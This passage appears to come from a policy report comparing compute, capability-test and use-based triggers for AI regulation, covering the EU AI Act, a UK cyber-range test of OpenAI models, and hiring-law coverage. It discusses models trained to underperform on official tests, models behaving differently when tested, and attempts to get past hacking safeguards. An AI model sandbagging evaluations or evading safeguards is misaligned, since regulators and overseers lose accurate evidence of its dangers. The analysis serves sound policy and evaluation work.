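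METR's chart plots loss against release date, however, not compute. The faster fall could be due to OpenAI using more compute, using it better, or both. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, the new models also have much higher operation counts, and compute remains as good a proxy as before. If it mostly used better methods, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is now far more capable than it would have been in 2025, and the case for lowering the threshold is much stronger. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the training compute of each model, preferably from several developers.

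Forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its main training runs for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at about the same time. If so, the bend in the line reflects one company catching up. This less dramatic explanation is plausible, and the steep part of the line covers less than a year of releases.

Lower loss may not translate directly into ability, either. Two indices of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a METR research note of 5 December. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, so one model can be better than another at predicting the next token without being equally better at working through a long answer.

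Some developers want to use loss itself as the measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released the data, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers to put more effort into that stage.

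### Compute after the main training run

A compute threshold has the same weakness if it counts only *pretraining*, the long first run on a large body of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training added little to the total (at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that nobody could keep remeasuring a model that many companies fine-tune. The AI Act instead counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve the model before its release.

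The Act's approach has held up better. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining in Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, and possibly in GPT-5. This is an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for each stage, the model exceeds the EU threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, although it would be well under if only pretraining counted.

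Neither method counts the compute a model uses while answering. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and can solve harder problems if they have more time. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up in three of four measures of ability. The speed-up came around the time that developers increased compute for answering, used more reinforcement learning and began training models to reason at length. Because these changes came within months of each other, the data can't show how much each contributed. A user who pays for ten times more reasoning may get a more capable system with the same training compute.

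### Distillation and divided training

*Distillation* means training a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. It exposes the clearest gap in how the EU counts compute, because the European Commission lets providers leave out the compute that went into the parent. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^24 to generate examples from it, and trains a small model on them with 4 × 10^24. The small model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold and a tenth of the parent's compute, although it may have much of the parent's ability.

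The Commission does close some related gaps. A developer that generates private training examples must count the compute used to generate all of them, including those it discards. It need not count the compute for publicly accessible examples, because they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its examples, but its competitors could then use them too.

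A single company can no longer stay under a compute threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so it adds the compute from both runs together. It also counts the compute used to build any existing model whose parameters the developer merges with others or uses as a starting point.

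A gap remains when a model passes from one company to another. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, less than the third that would normally make it a provider, and the first company's total is below 10^25. By these indicators alone, neither company has the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could still argue that the second company's changes were significant enough to make it a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

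Splitting a training run across several data centres doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't change a developer's legal position. If several organisations train a model together, the Commission usually regards their coordinator as the provider. But splitting a run makes the count harder to check, because a cloud company that hosts a quarter of the run sees only a quarter of the operations and may not know about the rest.

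Developers supply the compute figures, so until someone else checks them, a compute trigger depends on the company's word, as a trigger based on declared intent does. In principle, outsiders can check compute more easily than intent. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but three civil society groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

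### How many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models different compute thresholds would cover. They first projected the world's total AI compute, using growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided this between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

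| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Total models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Total models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

When Kumar and Manning wrote, Epoch AI's estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. Reaching the median of 165 would take about 37 more a year. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, so that pace is believable. These figures are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe and some companies that modify a model will become providers themselves.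 Kumar and Manning also used a database of notable models, which omits many obscure ones.

The last row of the table describes a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run. It would keep a regulator's workload steady, whereas a fixed threshold covers more new models each year. It also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a developer needs to know its duties before it starts training, and under a relative threshold those duties would depend on the size of a competitor's run, which the competitor may keep secret. If the largest run reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25 and a model like Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered, even though it would be just as able to help a criminal as before.

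A relative threshold therefore makes most sense for risks that are new at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what the largest models can do. For a known danger, a fixed threshold is better if someone keeps it up to date. Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is the growing number of smaller companies that can afford to cross it. How well society can cope with attacks and failures also matters.

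### Has the Commission moved the threshold?

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, and has said it could change the figure or add further thresholds.

Governments have mostly asked for a higher compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities in February 2026. In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk rules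 left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold, so 10^25 still applies.

Delay in updating the compute threshold causes problems whether the threshold is too low or too high. If it is too low, the AI Office spends its time on models that are nowhere near the frontier. The same threshold can also be too high for some dangers if better algorithms have made small models more capable, and the rules then fail to cover those models.

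### Both cases under a compute trigger

In Case A, the office assistant's training compute is the same whether the employer uses it to rank 400 applicants or to draft party invitations. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider must assess large-scale risks, which may include discrimination, but nobody has to check this employer's ranking. If training took less, the provider doesn't have even that duty, though the applicants face the same risk.

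A compute threshold works much better in Case B, as long as the model is large. A developer that trains the model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission and test the model, even if the advertising never mentions hacking. The developer can't escape by avoiding tests, because the size of the training run, rather than a bad test result, triggers the duty to test.

But a developer could build a model that specializes in hacking and stays under the threshold. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks brings the total to 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Someone could also download a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and use 10^24 FLOP to train it to break into networks. That is under 3% of the original compute, so the person who made the model dangerous would not normally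 count as its provider. The original developer would still have to consider such misuse in its risk assessment, but it might never see the modified version.

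## Measured capability as a trigger

A law can rely on tests of what a model can do instead of estimates based on the size of its training run. Such a law could cover a small hacking model that a compute threshold would miss. But somebody has to choose the test, run it well and decide which score is too high.

### From a feared harm to a duty

In Case B, the fear is that criminals will use the model to break into companies' networks. A regulator that wants a capability trigger first works out how such an attack would happen and which step most criminals can't manage alone. Suppose that step is getting through a network with no obvious weakness. The regulator then needs a task that requires this skill, such as attacking a simulated network, and a score, such as the share of attempts that succeed. It sets a threshold for the score and attaches duties to crossing it, such as vetting customers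 who want help with hacking.

A capability test can miss a dangerous model if the task is poorly chosen. For example, a model that writes convincing emails to trick employees out of their passwords could fail a test on a simulated network, because the network has no employees, but still help a criminal break into a real one.

Testers can instead measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, gives the example of a biological weapons test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model. Suppose 4 of 100 novices succeed without it and 12 of 100 succeed with it. A threshold of double the success rate without the model would cover this model, but an equally reasonable-sounding threshold of ten extra successes per 100 people would not.

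Fixed score thresholds also go out of date. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A legal threshold of 85% would have picked out an exceptional model in 2023 but an ordinary one two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and a threshold of 95% would never have applied to any model.

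### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's compute presumption is only a shortcut for judging capability. Under Article 51(1), an evaluation using suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, can establish directly that a model has high-impact capabilities. This route applies at any amount of training compute, so in principle it covers a small model that matches the most advanced ones. But Article 51 doesn't specify any benchmarks or scores. The Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation, and until it does, a provider can easily conclude that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP falls short.

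The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact standard. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. Designation is therefore an overall judgment in which measured capability is one element. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk.

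The provider carries the burden of proof for a model above the compute threshold, but the Commission must show that a model below it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons, so a mistaken designation could be slow to undo. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether it has designated any on capability grounds.

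### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a voluntary framework that describes dangerous capabilities in advance and the safeguards they require. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" and lower alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches those levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has linked capability thresholds to standards for security and for preventing misuse.

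The companies wrote these thresholds in words, so applying them takes judgment. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems are "many" and how strong a defence has to be. Anthropic or Google DeepMind could look at the same results and reach a different conclusion under its own framework.

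A company can also change a framework it wrote for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. A legal threshold would take longer to change. This is an advantage when competitors put pressure on a company, but a drawback when the test is out of date.

### The UK test of GPT-6.2 Astra

One of the most detailed public examples of a capability test is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, modelled on that of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute planted a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five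 hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

The institute gave three OpenAI models the task of breaking in without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
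| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so Astra's rate is probably higher than that. Even 78% is far more than an attacker needs, since one success may be enough and another attempt costs less than $200.

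The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Although they had no login details, they in effect started with a foothold in the network.

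OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity at launch, and the institute considers its own results to support that rating. The results match the part of OpenAI's definition about devising a new attack on a hardened target. The evidence is strong that the model can find its own way through a well-designed network, but weaker that it can get in from outside, because of the setup error. This gap matters because the definition requires an attack from start to finish. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

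The models ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for a trigger because safeguards can fail, and someone who steals the model can remove them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a rough illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and monitoring may stop a persistent user. A law can use the score without safeguards to decide whether duties apply, and the score with safeguards to judge whether the company has met them.

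### One model, several scores

Two reasonable testers can get very different scores from the same model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Both figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, and are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A law with a threshold of 80% would cover the model if it were tested with the adapted setup, but not with the standard one.

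The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms. But a criminal will use whichever setup works best, so a safety law should count the highest score a capable tester can get with a realistic amount of effort, and it must define that amount.

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by early 2026 a model with simple tools and prompts would solve 54% of the tasks on a test of repairing real software, while the best systems would solve 87%. Although these are forecasts, they suggest how much a model's tools and prompts can affect its score.

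A pass is therefore better evidence than a fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. According to Thesis9, the institute calls even the successful results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Chance also matters when testers make only a few attempts. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. A rule that applied at 5 successes would exempt the earlier version and cover the later one. The later version was probably better, since it also solved a second range that no model had solved. But a model with a constant 45% success rate would get 3 or fewer successes about 27% of the time and 6 or more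 about 26% of the time. A legal test with a threshold near 50% therefore needs many more than ten runs.

The choice of test also matters. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside company's evaluation carried out with OpenAI, the same two models solved 34 (15%) and 86 (38%) of 226 hacking challenges. Irregular graded its challenges by difficulty, so a regulator using them could have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol was improving. A regulator who counted only complete successes on Zero Energy would have had no warning before the jump.

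### Why a firm's own score may be too low

Model developers usually do much of the testing themselves, and a strict law would give them a reason to do it badly. Suppose thorough elicitation costs 200,000 euros and a superficial test costs 50,000. The weaker test saves 150,000 euros, so *c*, the cost of avoiding the rule, is −150,000 euros in the earlier condition *c* + *p* × *F* < *K*. If compliance costs 300,000 euros, the firm gains from weak testing as long as the expected penalty is below 450,000 euros. With a penalty of 5 million euros, regulators would have to catch weak testing at least 9% of the time to remove that gain.

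Companies sometimes publish results that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI gave its own model its highest cyber rating, Critical, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A high score can also attract customers, including security firms. But the Critical rating didn't prevent OpenAI from launching GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards. Companies would have less reason to look for high scores if those scores led to a long delay or a ban.

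A benchmark score can also overstate how well a model handles new problems if the model saw the test questions or similar ones during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the gap could be because the new problems are harder. A regulator relying on the old benchmark would overestimate the model's skill at attacking newly discovered flaws and couldn't distinguish it from a much better model that also scored 100%.

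A developer that wants to avoid duties could instead train a model to do badly on anything that looks like an official test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015.

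Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, then admitted using the software after American regulators made clear they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The regulators needed both a measurement outside the official test and the power to withhold approval. An AI regulator could similarly compare test scores with what customers get the model to do, and refuse to accept a low score until the developer explains the difference.

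Unlike a car, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested, even if its developer didn't intend this, so an honest company can report a misleading score.

Tests can also come too late. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release. OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November, and the institute's results appeared two weeks later. Long before outside testers receive a finished model, the developer's staff can use it and a thief can try to steal it. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but that works only if the company tests unfinished versions. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better methods, or after six months' worth of further improvements to a model.

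### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a measure that developers can take before a model has finished training. *Perplexity* is another way to express a model's loss after pretraining. With natural logarithms, the relationship is

perplexity = *e*^loss.

The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99, and that the loss had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average uncertainty about the next token, therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

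Under Pachocki's November 2026 proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would stop at a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is a capability trigger, and the obligation to stop is unusually heavy.

Perplexity avoids some of the problems with hacking tests. Developers can measure it without clever prompts or tools, and before they train the model to act as an assistant. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate to be one of several tracking measures.

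In his 4 December reply for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan accepted that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He compared loss with Anthropic's own capability index to support the objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces some of the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
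|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

An index like this combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which describes the method behind Anthropic's version, explains that it estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a simple form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

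1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Testers can therefore compare models that took different benchmarks, and replace an easy one without starting again. But a general index can hide a single dangerous skill, so a model that is mediocre at everything except hacking might get a modest number.

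A developer could game a limit on loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Such a limit would also encourage a shift towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as 0.76 at Anthropic, and only the trends are comparable. An independent body could hold a secret sample of text for every company to use, though it would have to keep the sample out of all their training data.

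Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers it far from certain that they would, especially if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve.

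Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements, which narrows the disagreement. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies. Loss looks more useful as an early warning that a model needs testing than as the limit itself. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to test, but o3 shows that a model can need testing even when loss is steady.

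### Independent tests and safety margins

Using independent testers removes much of the incentive to test weakly, but they need the model without its safeguards, time to develop good tools and prompts, and a way to check that they have the same version the company plans to use. They should also keep their tasks secret and replace them often. This takes a lot of work. One task, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

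A *safety margin* sets the trigger below the level that regulators think is dangerous. Suppose that level is a score of 80%, that scores rise by up to 8 points between tests, and that better elicitation could add 15 points. The trigger should then be 80 − 8 − 15 = 57%. But the two ARC-AGI-3 setups differed by almost 30 points, so 15 may be too small an allowance. Allowing 30 points for elicitation would lower the trigger to 42% and cover many more harmless models. No margin helps if the score goes straight from zero to 100%, so testers need to use tasks of graded difficulty or measure how far through an attack each model gets.

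Another way to handle uncertainty is to apply the duties whenever nobody can rule the danger out. Before the release of Astra, OpenAI said that, based on early results, it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Anthropic had used the same approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had done so.

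This default removes most of what a developer gains from running a weak test, because the developer now needs convincing evidence that its model lacks the capability in order to escape the duties. It also produces more false alarms, since that evidence gets harder to find as models improve. An easy test can help. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a planted route, so a model that can't get through it despite strong elicitation is unlikely to defeat Zero Energy. A regulator could exempt models that clearly fail the easier test and require a harder test or precautionary safeguards for the rest.

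### Case B under a capability trigger

The developer in Case B can't escape a capability trigger by leaving hacking out of its advertisements, by training a smaller model or, if the law requires a test, by not testing it. A small developer could afford to use a range that a regulator had already built, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, though expert elicitation would cost more.

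The trigger has to measure the dangerous skill itself. Article 51 compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, but a specialised hacking model might get ordinary scores on most benchmarks. The Commission could try to designate it, but the criteria in Annex XIII don't include hacking. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" fits this case much better because it describes the attack.

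Defenders can use a model's hacking ability to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, so a high score alone is a poor reason for a ban. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, and it continues to monitor those users. A law could require any developer whose model crosses the threshold to vet users in a similar way.

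Vetting can't control who uses a model that anyone can download, and whoever retrains one for hacking may never submit it for testing. The Decoder reports that on 70 hacking tasks, the best downloadable models now trail private models by four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on simulated networks. Controls on the developer in Case B may therefore delay criminals' access to this level of ability by only months, during which other companies can use the model to repair their software.

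## Rules triggered by the decision or setting in which AI is used

The office assistant in Case A is harmless until an employer uses it to rank job applicants. A use-based rule attaches duties to the hiring decision, whichever model or program produced the ranking.

A rule triggered by the decision or setting still applies when better training methods make a compute threshold obsolete, or when an employer uses a ten-year-old scoring formula instead of a language model. It can also impose duties that fit the harm, such as requiring a lender to explain a refusal or a hospital to check a dose. The drawback is that employers, lenders and hospitals vastly outnumber the developers of large models, and few of them can test the software they buy.

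Governor Newsom gave an early version of the argument when he vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that relied mainly on training compute. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to measure capability. He agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a different law on frontier developers.

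In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. These views don't commit them to a particular legal trigger, but if a bank's procedures largely determine how AI affects its customers, a regulator has good reason to examine those procedures.

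### Harm without a responsible deployer

Duties on deployers work best when a regulator can find the deployer and someone can still correct the harm. In Case A, a regulator can find the employer, and the employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. In Case B, the deployer is a criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network and won't comply with a duty to post a notice or commission an audit.

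Some feared harms would leave no deployer in charge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort "loss of control" into three degrees. A *deviation* is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They don't estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios. A penalty after the event would be useless in the strict case, so anyone who takes that case seriously needs rules that apply earlier, to a developer or to whoever first connects the system to something important.

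This is a good objection to relying on deployers alone, but a weaker one to rules based on the setting, because those rules can impose duties before anything goes wrong. For example, a law could require approval before any AI system controls part of a power grid. Stix and colleagues themselves concentrate on where systems run and what they may do there, since researchers still understand too little about how capabilities contribute to loss of control.

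### How much influence brings a tool under the law

Software seldom makes a decision about a person alone, so a law on automated decisions has to define how much influence the software must have for the law to apply. Suppose one manager at the employer in Case A reads all 400 applications, forms a view of each and treats the assistant's ranking as a second opinion, while another looks through the ranking for ten minutes and approves it.

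Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends on how an employer uses an AI tool's ranking of candidates. Under the city rule in American Legal Publishing's *§ 5-300 Definitions*, the law covers an employer that relies solely on the ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, the law applies if the employer's formula gives 40% of the weight to the ranking, 35% to an interview and 25% to experience. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 36% and 31%, the law no longer applies, although most of the same people would probably get the job.

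Colorado's new law has no such comparison. The legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which would have regulated "high-risk" systems, weeks before it was due to start on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It starts on 1 January 2027 unless it is delayed by a legal challenge from xAI, which was pending in May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

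The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which the bill says it can do by ranking. A ranking with 33% of the weight in a hiring decision would therefore count if it changed who got the job.

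The hurried manager clearly falls under this law, but the careful manager might not. The law firm ZwillGen finds no blanket exclusion for human review, but thinks an employer might argue that the tool has no material influence if a person checks every output against the underlying information and judges independently. That would be hard to prove, because a manager who has seen the ranking can't easily show that the same people would have been interviewed without it.

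California's privacy regulations give employers a clearer way to avoid coverage. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and employers already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A tool is not covered if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Coverage can therefore depend on whether a manager reviews the output carefully or hurries through it.

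Colorado also defines meaningful human review, but uses it as a remedy. A rejected applicant can ask for review by a trained person who looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output", and the employer must provide it to the extent commercially reasonable. In California, an employer that already reviews every ranking properly has no duties under the privacy regulations, so its applicants get no notice that might prompt them to question the review. Separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give them some protection by applying discrimination law to tools that only facilitate a human decision. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules for the state's employers as increasingly complex.

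The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the narrowest wording. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person overseeing it has the authority and competence to change the result, although one click by a manager would be enough on a literal reading.

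The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender information on a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score, it refused to disclose how it weighted the factors and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could demand an explanation under these rules only from the lender, which couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

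This reasoning would apply well to a recruitment platform that scores candidates and sells the scores to employers. It fits Case A less well, because the assistant ranks people on the employer's instructions, and the employer is probably responsible for both the ranking and the decision.

| Rule | Careful manager | Hurried manager |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Applies only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules another conclusion | Applies |
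| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies if the ranking affects who gets the job | Applies |
| California's privacy regulations | Don't apply | Apply |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doesn't apply | Probably applies, because the approval is a token one |

In a common arrangement between the two, a manager may read the top 20 applications carefully and never open the other 380. Those 380 people lost the job because of the ranking alone. A regulator should therefore ask whether a person reviewed the complainant's application, since careful review of the finalists doesn't help the others. The EU AI Act avoids this difficulty for systems intended for hiring, because human review doesn't change their risk class.

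### What the employer and the provider owe

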